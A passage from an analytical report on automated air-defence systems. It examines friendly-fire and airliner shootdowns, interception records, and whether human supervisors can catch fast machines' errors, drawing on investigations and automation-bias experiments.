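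By October 2026, the Israeli military had counted 31,000 launches at Israel in three years of war, according to HaCohen (2026), *100,000 Targets Attacked, 31,000 Launches at Israel*, on the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat. The count does not include an interception rate.

The largest recent intercept totals come from the two wars with Iran. TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones* reported that Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who runs the US Army's missile defence, said his soldiers had engaged 125 ballistic missiles in the 12-day war of June 2025 and more than 1,200 missiles and drones in the 2026 war. Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command told Congress that US and partner forces intercepted more than 6,000 drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles in 2026. These wars were a much heavier test than 2003, when Patriot made nine intercepts. Both men were counting their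 own side's successes, and neither included the number of missiles and drones that got through, but no crew could have calculated so many intercepts by hand.

The clearest case for machine speed in the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthi movement began attacking ships in late 2023, involves the Phalanx, the same kind of gun that did not fire aboard the Stark. On 30 January 2024, a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx shot it down, US officials told CNN. If the missile was about as fast as an Exocet, it was about six seconds from hitting the ship. Longer-range weapons had stopped earlier missiles much further out, but this time the gun was the last defence left.

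The broader Red Sea figures are mostly counts of shots fired. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the Navy's surface forces, said in January 2025 that ships there had fired 200 long-range missiles, 160 shells from their main guns and about 20 other missiles. Crews often fire more than one weapon at a target, so the number of interceptions is lower. His total also does not separate automatic engagements from those a person approved. The Houthis claimed several times to have hit US warships, including an aircraft carrier, and the Navy denied it.

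### When these weapons hit the wrong thing

Writers on autonomous weapons often cite three accidents with automatic guns. The weapon misidentified something in two of them.

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired Silkworm anti-ship missiles towards the battleship USS Missouri, and a British destroyer shot one down. The Missouri had launched chaff, clouds of metallic strips that produce false radar echoes. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri, which was two or three miles away in the line of fire, but killed nobody. Nothing in the gun's criteria kept it from firing when a friendly ship was in the way.

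The second accident happened in June 1996, when the Japanese destroyer Yugiri was practising gunnery with the US Navy in the Pacific. A US A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the ship's Phalanx gun, which locked on to the aircraft instead. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that an officer had ordered the gun to fire before the aircraft was out of its range, so human error contributed to the accident along with the gun's selection of the wrong target.

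The third example is the deadliest and the weakest. In October 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun swung round during an exercise at Lohatla and fired a burst along the line of neighbouring guns, killing nine soldiers. Early press reports suggested a software fault, but the official inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. The accident still appears in discussions of killer robots, although the gun had not classified the soldiers as anything. It is therefore evidence about the safety of powered guns and has little to do with how well computers identify targets.

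Iron Dome's errors are more common and much less harmful. The best known happened on 25 March 2018, when Hamas, which ruled Gaza, held a live-fire exercise. The system mistook machine-gun fire for rockets heading towards the Israeli community of Zikim. *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing* (Gross) reports that batteries launched about 20 interceptors, while *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* (Ahronheim, 2018) reports 10. Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, said the operators had five seconds to decide. He blamed "oversensitivity" and denied any human or technical error, according to *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'* (Zitun).

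In signal detection terms, Haimovich was describing a low firing threshold. The army had deliberately set it low because of unrest on the border, and he said this was worth the wasted interceptors. The Jewish Press quotes him as saying that the army set it differently on the northern front. The system's sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell a bullet from a rocket, had not changed.

Similar errors happened before and after. In 2015 a battery fired at gunfire after an upgrade had made the system highly sensitive, and the interceptor blew up in mid-air, according to Ynet's *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015). The Jerusalem Post's *Rocket alert sirens sound near Gaza border* describes a launch that the army blamed on an "incorrect identification". In July 2026 a battery mistakenly launched at Israel's own artillery fire, according to Israel National News' *Interceptor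 mistakenly launched in response to IDF artillery fire* (2026).

These launches hurt few people, if any, but one may have led to an attack. Israeli tanks shelled two Hamas positions after the 2018 false alarm, and Gross suggests that the army may have mistakenly believed Hamas had been aiming at Israel.

### What the successes have in common

The Next Web's 2018 opinion article *The panic over lethal automated weapons systems is unfounded* asks why people who trust close-in guns to destroy only the right targets do not trust other autonomous weapons in the same way. The guns' record depends partly on where and when people switch them on.

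Most of the objects these weapons stop, such as sea-skimming missiles and falling mortar shells, have speeds and paths that airliners and friendly jets don't share, so even a simple rule separates them well. The weapons also guard a small, fixed area, so the computer can ignore anything that will miss it. There is usually little harmless traffic within that area, and where there is some, as over the bases in Iraq, the software stops the gun from firing. A wrong shot usually just wastes ammunition and disturbs people's sleep.

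Captains also keep the guns out of automatic much of the time, as Brindel did. Nobody has published the hours that ships' guns spend in automatic near friendly aircraft, so the small number of accidents does not give an error rate. Keeping the guns out of automatic limits accidents but makes a missed engagement more likely, and on the Stark a missed engagement led to 37 deaths.

In 2003, Patriot had broad criteria and operated among many friendly aircraft, so it lacked most of these advantages. The Yugiri's gun failed when a friendly aircraft was inside the area the gun was guarding, and the Jarrett's gun failed because another ship was behind its target.

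Drones lack the distinctive speed of rockets and shells. Many fly about as fast as a light aircraft or a helicopter, and friendly forces use them too. US forces have relied on the C-RAM gun against militia drones over Baghdad's Green Zone, according to Army Recognition's *US Army C-RAM proves counter-drone role against Iranian drone attack*, although the Army built the gun to stop rockets and shells. It has always operated with friendly people all around it, according to TWZ's *Centurion’s Roaring Whips Of Exploding Shells Are Still Engaging Rockets*. Iron Dome has also launched interceptors after an apparent false identification of a drone, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF opens probe after rocket alarms ‘unnecessarily’ sound in Sderot, border towns*.

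Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* cites US Navy officials who said engineers adjusted the radars of Aegis ships in real time to cope with mixed missile and drone attacks in the Red Sea. The Navy also sent carrier aircraft to help stop the attacks. This put friendly jets in the airspace the ships were watching, and USS Gettysburg shot one down.

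Mass attacks can also exhaust a defence's interceptors. Armstrong's model suggests that systems with high interception rates are more fragile when overloaded. A battery that normally stops 90% of rockets lets through ten times its usual share once it runs out of interceptors, while one that normally stops half lets through only twice its usual share. As the time budget showed, a faster computer lets a ship engage more targets, but it does not add interceptors.

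Wrong shots also matter more when interceptors are scarce. Haimovich could afford to spend a million dollars' worth of missiles on a false alarm in 2018, and said he did not fear running out. TWZ reported estimates from the think tank CSIS that the United States had about 2,300 Patriot interceptors before the 2026 war with Iran and 759 to 827 by late July. With stocks that low, a commander who fires at every doubtful track may have nothing left for the next real missile.

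## Why do modern air defences still hit friendly and civilian aircraft?

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two fighters from the aircraft carrier it was protecting. The Gettysburg carried a later version of Aegis, the combat system the Vincennes used in 1988. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh oversaw a 152-page investigation, which the Navy released a year later with some passages blacked out. No other recent shootdown has such a full public record. Public information about the four US fighters apparently lost to friendly fire in 2026 comes mostly from short official statements and unnamed officials.

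### Two missiles from the Gettysburg

The Gettysburg's crew coordinated air defence for all the ships in the carrier USS Harry S. Truman's strike group. But TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that, according to investigators, the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. It reached the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before the shooting, and took no part in planning the carrier's first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen.

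The timings below come mainly from the Air Force Times account of the investigation.

| Time on 21 December (GMT) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The Truman launches its strike aircraft |
| 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16, the data link that shares positions between ships and jets, is down |
| Later that evening | The Houthis retaliate sooner than expected, and commanders reassign strike jets to defend the ships |
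| 23:25–23:26 | The Gettysburg fires one missile at each of two Super Hornets returning to the carrier |
| About 23:30 | The strike group's watch officer has still not ordered a cease-fire |

A US official told TWZ that the strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones that night, according to *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The crew of the first Super Hornet, which had been refuelling other jets, saw the launch and assumed the Gettysburg was shooting at a drone. When the missile turned towards them, they ejected, and both survived. The crew of the other jet lit the afterburners and watched the second missile pass a plane's length or two behind them.

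### What the watch believed

The Gettysburg's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had been failing on and off for weeks. According to crew descriptions reported by TWZ, the display showed old replies, left out replies in the encrypted military mode, or did not match replies to tracks in the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that merges radar data from several ships and aircraft. CAPSS (2026), an Indian air-power think tank, says the ship deployed with known problems in its IFF, CEC and Link 16.

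The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch in the ship's combat information center changed while the jets were returning, and the new watch did not know that the IFF was faulty. The two jets appeared as unknown contacts, although "multiple data points" should have identified them as friendly. The Air Force Times adds that people on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

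A simple calculation shows how much these two beliefs could mislead a crew. Suppose the ship tracks four hostile objects and 20 friendly aircraft during an evening, so the odds that any one track is hostile start at 1 to 5. As before, assume that hostile objects never answer an IFF query and 2% of friendly aircraft fail to. Silence then multiplies the odds by 50, so the odds that a silent track is hostile are 10 to 1. But if the ship's own equipment loses half the replies, about 51% of friendly aircraft will seem silent. Silence then multiplies the odds by only about two, and a silent track is more likely to be friendly, by about 5 to 2. A crew unaware of the fault will overestimate how strongly silence indicates a hostile track.

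The belief that every friendly aircraft had landed was worse, because it reduces the count of friendly aircraft from 20 to zero. Any unknown track must then be hostile or a false echo. Another minute of watching the same screen would not have helped much, because the crew had already ruled out a friendly aircraft.

Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on a naval cryptology website, says the cruiser's missile system automatically sends an encrypted IFF challenge before every shot and does not fire if it gets a friendly reply. If so, the last safeguard was automatic and very fast, but it would have depended on IFF, the same kind of check that was already unreliable on the ship's displays. The available accounts do not explain why the safeguard failed to stop either missile.

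Other sources of information were also weak that night. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land on the ship, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. The Gettysburg and the Truman gave the returning pilots conflicting information.

### Did the crew run out of time?

Early reports suggested that time pressure contributed to a US Navy cruiser shooting down a friendly fighter jet in the Red Sea. The Maritime Executive noted that crews there have only seconds to decide whether to fire at a Houthi anti-ship missile. However, investigators concluded that people across the strike group had both the information and the time to prevent the shootdown. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigators faulted the watch for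 not providing "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague is making a mistake.

This finding covers the whole strike group and does not include how many seconds Captain Justin Hodges of the Gettysburg had for each decision. He may have felt he had almost none. The investigators called his decision "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him, but also found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain his understanding of it. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the accumulated risk.

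After the first launch, quicker action to cancel a shot would have helped. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and TWZ reports that people on the Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The ship fired the second missile within about a minute of the first. According to Task & Purpose, investigators thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped that shot. A computer that passed a pilot's distress call straight to the firing console might have spared the second jet's crew a terrifying few seconds.

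The effect of letting Aegis fire by itself is harder to judge. It would have lacked the same IFF replies, and it might have fired at the third Super Hornet that the ship tracked that night, which the crew left alone. But a computer would not have treated every jet as landed unless someone had entered that, and it could have kept warning each new watch that the IFF was faulty.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to insufficient joint training, a lack of forceful backup and poor cohesion. It does not mention the equipment. Yet one Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships well beyond the cruisers, and another said the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. The repairs and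 the training address different causes, and the investigation supports both.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At about seven in the morning on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM reported in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down the jets during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. The statement did not specify whether the missiles came from the ground or from another aircraft. Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

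People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible for shooting down three US F-15Es (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). According to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, the Wall Street Journal reported that a single F/A-18 fired three missiles and hit all three jets while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. The Journal cited three people familiar with initial reports.

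Other evidence is consistent with an air-to-air shot. A former fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six people suggested heat-seeking missiles with small warheads, fired from behind. A video circulated online that appears to show a Hornet attacking an F-15E at close range, but The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E* (2026) could not confirm that it was genuine. In the first days, New Lines Magazine thought a Kuwaiti Patriot battery was the more likely cause, which would make this a repeat of 2003.

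Later reports have added little. In June, Iranian state television interviewed three masked men who said they had flown two old F-5 jets below 50 feet, bombed a US base in Kuwait and caused the confusion. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports their claim and describes the single-Hornet account as uncorroborated. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) noted that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire and cites only Central Command.

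If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire, a person made this mistake at what may have been visual range. The former fighter pilot said a pilot would normally query the other aircraft's transponder and, if there was no friendly answer, fly close enough to look. He said an F-15 that did not answer but was flying normally would still not be a lawful target without some sign of hostile intent. Nobody has established publicly whether the F-15Es' transponders were on or whether the Kuwaiti jet was connected to Link 16. The Aviationist also wrote that a deliberate act could not be ruled out, which would make the case irrelevant to any comparison of errors.

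The Kuwaiti forces had reason to be nervous. An Iranian drone had killed six US soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before, and the Kuwaiti defence ministry said its forces had confronted hostile aerial targets around dawn. A pilot in that position might well fire on less evidence than usual. Automation could have helped him by showing where the friendly jets were, without needing authority to fire.

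The three losses do not yet give a reliable error rate. Admiral Brad Cooper said on 3 March that 200 fighters had carried out 2,000 strikes. Three losses in 2,000 strikes would be one in about 670, compared with one in 20,500 sorties for the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. But a strike is not the same as a sortie, and ending the count the day after the losses makes the rate look high. The three losses may also come from one pilot's misjudgement, in which case treating them as three independent errors would triple the apparent rate.

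### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026, a US Air Force F-16 pilot ejected near the coast of Oman and an uncrewed boat picked the pilot up. Two days later, in its first public explanation, Central Command said its preliminary assessment was that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another US aircraft". Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, report that the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats to shipping and US forces, and that a full investigation is under way.

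The Pentagon has avoided the words "friendly fire" in describing the loss of the F-16 that crashed in the Strait of Hormuz (Phillips, 2026, *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*). Central Command did not specify what kind of aircraft fired or what weapon it used, and *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet directly. Before Central Command's statement, investigators' leading theory was a shot from a second F-16, and the alternative was an Iranian missile, according to a New York Times report cited in *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026). Iran's armed forces also blamed a second F-16, but the semi-official Mehr news agency gave a conflicting account.

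If the second F-16 fired, its pilot presumably made the decision, since an F-16 does not normally choose its own targets. But the pilot would have relied on a radar, an IFF interrogator and perhaps a track sent by someone else. An error in any of these could have caused the shot, so it is too early to call this unaided human error.

*Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) counts four US fighters lost to apparent friendly fire in the war. As of early October, the Congressional Research Service lists one F-15E destroyed over Iran and one A-10 attack jet brought down by enemy fire. Friendly forces have therefore apparently destroyed more US fighters than the enemy has, though the comparison partly reflects how little Iran's air defences achieved against crewed jets.

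### Two airliners

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737, took off from Tehran on 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq. Iran expected retaliation but had not closed its airspace. A mobile air-defence unit of the Revolutionary Guard fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 176 people aboard.

According to the final report that Iran's civil aviation authority published in March 2021, the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it, so every direction on its display was wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner leaving Tehran's main airport on a normal route therefore looked like an object flying towards the capital. The operator detected it at 06:13:56 local time and tried to report it 23 seconds later, but his message did not reach the command centre. He fired at 06:14:41 without the approval his orders required.

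The operator who shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 had at least 45 seconds to decide. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who then commanded the Revolutionary Guard's aerospace force, said soon after the crash that the operator had ten seconds and had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile. More radar readings would have shown the same false heading, because the alignment error affected all of them. The airliner's steady climb was better evidence that it was not a missile. A working line to the command centre would have helped even more, because the authorities had a record of departing flights.

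Not everyone accepts Iran's explanation. A Canadian government forensic team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence of a premeditated attack. It thought the operator had probably misidentified the airliner, but it criticised Iran for blaming low-ranking personnel and leaving senior officials' decisions unexplained. A month earlier, an Ontario judge had found that the attack was intentional, in a civil case that Iran did not defend. If the judge was right, the shootdown does not belong in this comparison.

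On 25 December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 was flying from Baku to Grozny, in southern Russia, while Ukrainian drones were attacking the area. The crew lost satellite navigation, tried to land in fog and then turned back. Soon afterwards they reported what they thought was a bird strike. The damaged Embraer jet crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard.

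Kazakhstan's preliminary report of February 2025 describes holes in the fuselage and tail and metal fragments that did not come from the aircraft, but it does not name a weapon. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin told Azerbaijan's president that Russian air defences had launched two missiles at a Ukrainian drone, and that they had exploded about ten metres from the airliner. He also mentioned technical faults in the air-defence system.

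If Putin's account is accurate, the crew may have classified its target correctly and still hit an airliner. That would resemble a 1991 accident in which a ship's gun shot at chaff and hit the battleship behind it. In July 2025 Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, published a different account, which it attributed to the officer in charge of the launcher. He said that fog had kept him from seeing the target and that he fired on an order given by telephone. Nobody has publicly authenticated the statement. Under either version, Russia could have prevented the deaths by keeping airliners out of the area before its batteries fired.

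### The frigate that asked first

The German frigate Hessen joined the European Union's mission to protect shipping in the Red Sea in February 2024. Within days it fired two missiles at a drone it could not identify, which turned out to be an American MQ-9 Reaper. Both missiles missed because of a technical defect, according to the German press.

Germany's defence ministry said the ship had first asked the allies operating in the region whether the drone was theirs, and none had claimed it. The ministry learned only afterwards that the drone was not hostile. According to German press reports, the Reaper was flying without an IFF signal on a separate American mission.

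Unlike the Patriot and Gettysburg crews, this crew took the time to look for evidence outside its own sensors. Its query failed because it did not reach the people who controlled the drone. A computer could have sent the same query in a fraction of a second and received the same useless answer.

### The cases side by side

The table lists the recent cases alongside those of 1988 and 2003. Where accounts conflict, it gives the official investigation's findings or marks the claim as reported.

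| Case | Time available | Who decided to fire | What the machine showed | Missing information that would probably have stopped the shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Six and a half minutes; under four for the captain | The Vincennes's captain | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | The correct height, reported aloud, or contact with air traffic control |
| RAF Tornado, 2003 | About a minute at most | The Patriot crew | An anti-radiation missile | An IFF reply, or a wider picture of the airspace |
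| US Navy Hornet, 2003 | Probably seconds | Disputed: the command post, or the automatic mode | A ballistic missile | Flight data, which another battery checked |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | 45 seconds | The launcher's operator, without approval | An object flying towards Tehran | The true heading, or word from the command centre |
| US Reaper, 2024 (missed) | Enough to ask allies | The Hessen's command | An unidentified drone | American notice of the flight |
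| US Navy Super Hornets, 2024 (one missed) | Enough, according to investigators | The Gettysburg's captain | Unknown contacts | Word that the IFF was faulty and jets were still in the air |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, 2024 | Not published | A Russian air-defence crew or its commander | Not published | The airliner's position |
| US F-15Es, 2026 | Not published | Reportedly one Kuwaiti pilot | Not published | Probably an IFF reply or a close look |
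| US F-16, 2026 | Not published | Apparently the crew of another US aircraft | Not published | Not known |

Six of the nine cases have a fairly full record, and in all six someone on the defender's side, or an ally, had the missing information. The Truman's crew knew which jets had not landed, and Iranian controllers knew that a Boeing had just left the airport. Looking at the same target more often with the same radar could not have provided most of this information. It had to reach the person or computer making the decision, and in several cases a data link, radio relay or telephone line had failed.

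Machine speed might help prevent these strikes by speeding up the exchange of information. A network can send an airliner's flight plan to every battery in a region much faster than people can telephone it. Batteries whose crews make every decision to fire would benefit too. A battery that fires sooner without this information will make the same mistakes.

All nine shots also came during or soon after a real attack, or when the defenders expected one. Defenders then think the base rate of threats is high, and sometimes they are right. The Gettysburg's crew had to stop cruise missiles that night. A commander who raised the firing threshold everywhere would avoid some false engagements but might lose a ship.

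### The shots nobody fired

People decided to fire in at least seven of the nine cases, and perhaps in all of them. This does not show that people are more error-prone than machines, because a person approves most air-defence shots and so will be involved in most mistaken ones. If people approved eight of every nine shots and automatic modes handled the ninth, eight human errors and one automatic error would imply equal error rates. Nobody has published the real proportions.

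The table also includes only cases in which someone fired at the wrong aircraft, so it excludes the Stark, whose crew held fire and lost 37 sailors. It leaves out some false engagements as well. Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Russian-made missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014 with 298 people aboard, is missing because there is no reliable public account of what the launcher's crew saw.

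Records rarely include correct decisions to hold fire. The known examples came to light through investigations of nearby shootdowns. The frigate Sides ignored the airliner that the Vincennes shot down, for example, and a Patriot battery did not fire on the second Hornet in 2003. The public learned of the third jet, which the Gettysburg tracked but did not fire on, only when the Navy released its investigation a year later. Judged by that night alone, the ship's crew fired on two of every three friendly jets it tracked. The crew must also have tracked many friendly aircraft without firing, in the Red Sea and before, but the published findings do not count them.

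Near misses can also go unreported. Task & Purpose notes that Central Command's first statement about the Gettysburg mentioned only one aircraft. The press learned about the second from an unnamed source. If the first missile had also missed, the public might not have heard of either shot.

The best available denominator for an error rate in the Red Sea is the Navy's count of 200 long-range missiles fired there. If that count includes the two that the Gettysburg fired towards friendly jets, they make up about 1% of the total. Estimating the risk to a friendly aircraft flying past a warship would require knowing how many thousands of flights passed safely.

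The Navy may have the data to estimate that risk. More than 30 US surface ships have fought in the recent Middle East operations. If their systems kept recordings like the Vincennes's, analysts could count how often each ship tracked a friendly aircraft, how often its crew or computer labelled that aircraft unknown or hostile, and how often somebody then held fire. They could also compare how long the crews took in each case to test whether quicker decisions were more accurate.

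## Can a human supervisor catch a fast machine's mistakes?

A person decided to fire in at least seven of the nine cases in the table above. Under supervised autonomy, the person instead has to notice that the machine is about to make a mistake and stop it in time. US policy relies on this safeguard, since Directive 3000.09's exemption for weapons that defend against very fast attacks requires an operator to supervise them.

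### The veto window

The veto window is the time a supervisor has left for checking a target. It starts from the machine's time to act, which runs from the moment the machine displays its decision to the last moment when anyone can stop the shot. The supervisor spends part of that time just reacting:

veto window = machine's time to act − (time to notice + time to understand + time to intervene)

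Suppose a supervisor takes 3 seconds to notice an alert, 4 to understand what the machine is about to fire on and 2 to stop it, for a total of 9 seconds. Suppose also that only a 20-second voice call to a neighbouring ship could reveal an error. The table applies these figures to the ship in the earlier time budget, whose computer classifies a missile 5 seconds after detection.

| What the computer does | Time to act | Veto window | Does the call fit? |
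|---|---|---|---|
| Fires as soon as it has classified the track | None | None: 9 s short | No |
| Fires at once, but the crew can destroy the interceptor in flight | 19 s | 10 s | No |
| Waits until the latest possible launch, missile at 300 m/s | 48 s | 39 s | Yes |
| Waits until the latest possible launch, missile at 850 m/s | 10 s | 1 s | No |

There is time for the call only if the computer waits and the missile is slow. Otherwise the supervisor can guess but can't check. The supervisor of a fast computer therefore has time to check only if the commander makes the computer hold fire, which means giving up a second or third shot.

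The supervisor also needs evidence that the machine did not use. In the earlier base-rate example, a computer labelled 30 tracks hostile, 10 of them wrongly. A supervisor who vetoed a tenth of the 30 at random would, on average, save one friendly aircraft and let two attackers through. A supervisor with access to flight plans might catch eight of the ten friendly aircraft and wrongly veto one attacker. A supervisor who only reread the computer's display would probably approve all 30.

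### Long quiet watches

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, the Army's air-defence centre, asked researchers how Patriot crews could be vigilant at the right moment. He described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". For the Patriot Vigilance project, John Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents on the 2003 shootdowns, interviewing people and watching crews train.

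Hawley concluded that people cannot stay highly alert for long periods in which nothing unusual happens. Automation gives operators less to do but more status indicators to watch. When something goes wrong, they are slower to detect it and take control than people who have been running the system themselves. After a long, quiet watch, operators therefore need more of the veto window to notice and understand a problem. US Patriot batteries in 2003 averaged one engagement every 130 days, so nearly every watch was quiet.

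The crews' trust in the system made this worse. Army tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but Hawley found that the information never reached operator training or the crews' written procedures. Crews went on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile, so they had no reason to use the veto.

The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. Crews practised firing procedures much as they practised setting up the equipment. Evaluators checked whether they completed the routine, so a crew could pass every evaluation without ever having to decide that the computer was wrong. The Army also put inexperienced soldiers in key positions in the battery control vans and at the battalion command posts.

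Hawley warns against blaming the operators, who did what the Army had trained them to do. He traces the errors to decisions that software engineers, trainers and commanders made years earlier. *Machine Failing* (2024), which presents four military case studies, including the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, gives software a larger role. It argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the Patriot malfunction, which grew out of a disconnect between the Army's users and its contractors. Both accounts hold that developers left a fault in place, and Hawley's evidence shows that the Army knew of it. But a supervisor may still catch a malfunction that was not prevented. If Riggs's sources are right, the officers at the southern battery caught a false missile track by examining the flight data.

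Hawley's research is a case study. He did not measure how attentive the crews were or compare them with crews trained in another way, so it cannot show how much each factor contributed. In its favour, he had set out most of the argument in a 1992 paper. He says a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

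It is unclear whether the 2003 crews had a veto. In Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots*, the ethicist Heather Roff describes an on-screen warning that the system will fire unless the operator acts, and says the operators did nothing. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 CNA report that an operator approved the shot at the Hornet "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". Hawley, by contrast, says a launcher fired automatically when the crew brought it to ready. An inattentive operator prevents a shot in semi-automatic mode but allows it in automatic mode. If operators approve whatever the computer recommends, however, both modes produce the same shots.

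### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

The US Army and Navy have run similar machines in opposite ways. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the modes of the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which are nearly identical. Both systems can run semi-automatically or automatically.

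Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because a ballistic missile leaves little time to decide. The Navy preferred human decisions in its training and doctrine. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned crews that their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty.

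Although the service taught its people to doubt their equipment, the same manual said that if time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives, the crew "must assume that the contact is an enemy". Under that rule, human supervision would do little to protect a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

Both approaches led to fatal errors, and CSET concludes that neither is fail-safe. The comparison cannot show which is safer because the accidents are few, the missions differed, and nobody has published how many harmless tracks each system could have fired on. An Aegis ship also has many more people to question a track than a Patriot van does, so any difference might come from crew size.

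The Aegis computer on the Vincennes had the airliner's correct height and a civilian code, but the crew mostly failed to read that data, which is different from distrusting it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) instead presents the case as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own worse judgement. It claims that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this. Teaching sailors to trust the computer more would not have helped the air-warfare officer, who wasn't looking at his display.

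### Experiments with fast and slow advice

Unlike accident reports, laboratory experiments can measure how often people accept wrong advice. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, tested whether the speed of the advice matters. Seventeen participants in virtual-reality headsets watched a dark landscape from a simulated drone and had 2.5 seconds to judge whether each object was a target. An AI coloured the marker around the object red for a target and blue for anything else. In some blocks of trials the advice was instant and 78% reliable, and in others it came 0.9 to 1.6 seconds later and was 90% reliable.

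| | Instant advice | Delayed advice |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Overall accuracy, weighted by the AI's reliability | About 79% | About 87% |
| The AI's accuracy alone | 78% | 90% |

The last two rows matter most for a supervisor. People added about one percentage point to the AI's accuracy when its advice was instant. When the advice was delayed, they lowered accuracy by about three points because they overruled correct advice more often than they caught errors. Teams of one person and an AI still did better when the AI was slower and more reliable.

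Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice causes "blind compliance", while a delay lets people form their own view first. Their experiment can't establish this, because the two AIs differed in reliability as well as speed. Participants should have trusted the less reliable AI less, which makes an effect of timing plausible. But some may have answered before the delayed colour appeared, in which case they weren't resisting the advice. The experiment also had no trials without advice, so nobody knows how well these 17 people would have done alone.

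The researchers then simulated teams by pooling the recorded answers. When the AI was wrong, eight-person teams reached 74% accuracy with instant advice, against 100% with delayed advice. Instant advice had led people to make the same mistakes on the same objects, so a pooled vote could not correct them. The agreement between two Patriot batteries about the Hornet may have had a similar flaw, if Postol was right that their radars created each other's false tracks.

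### How often people give way

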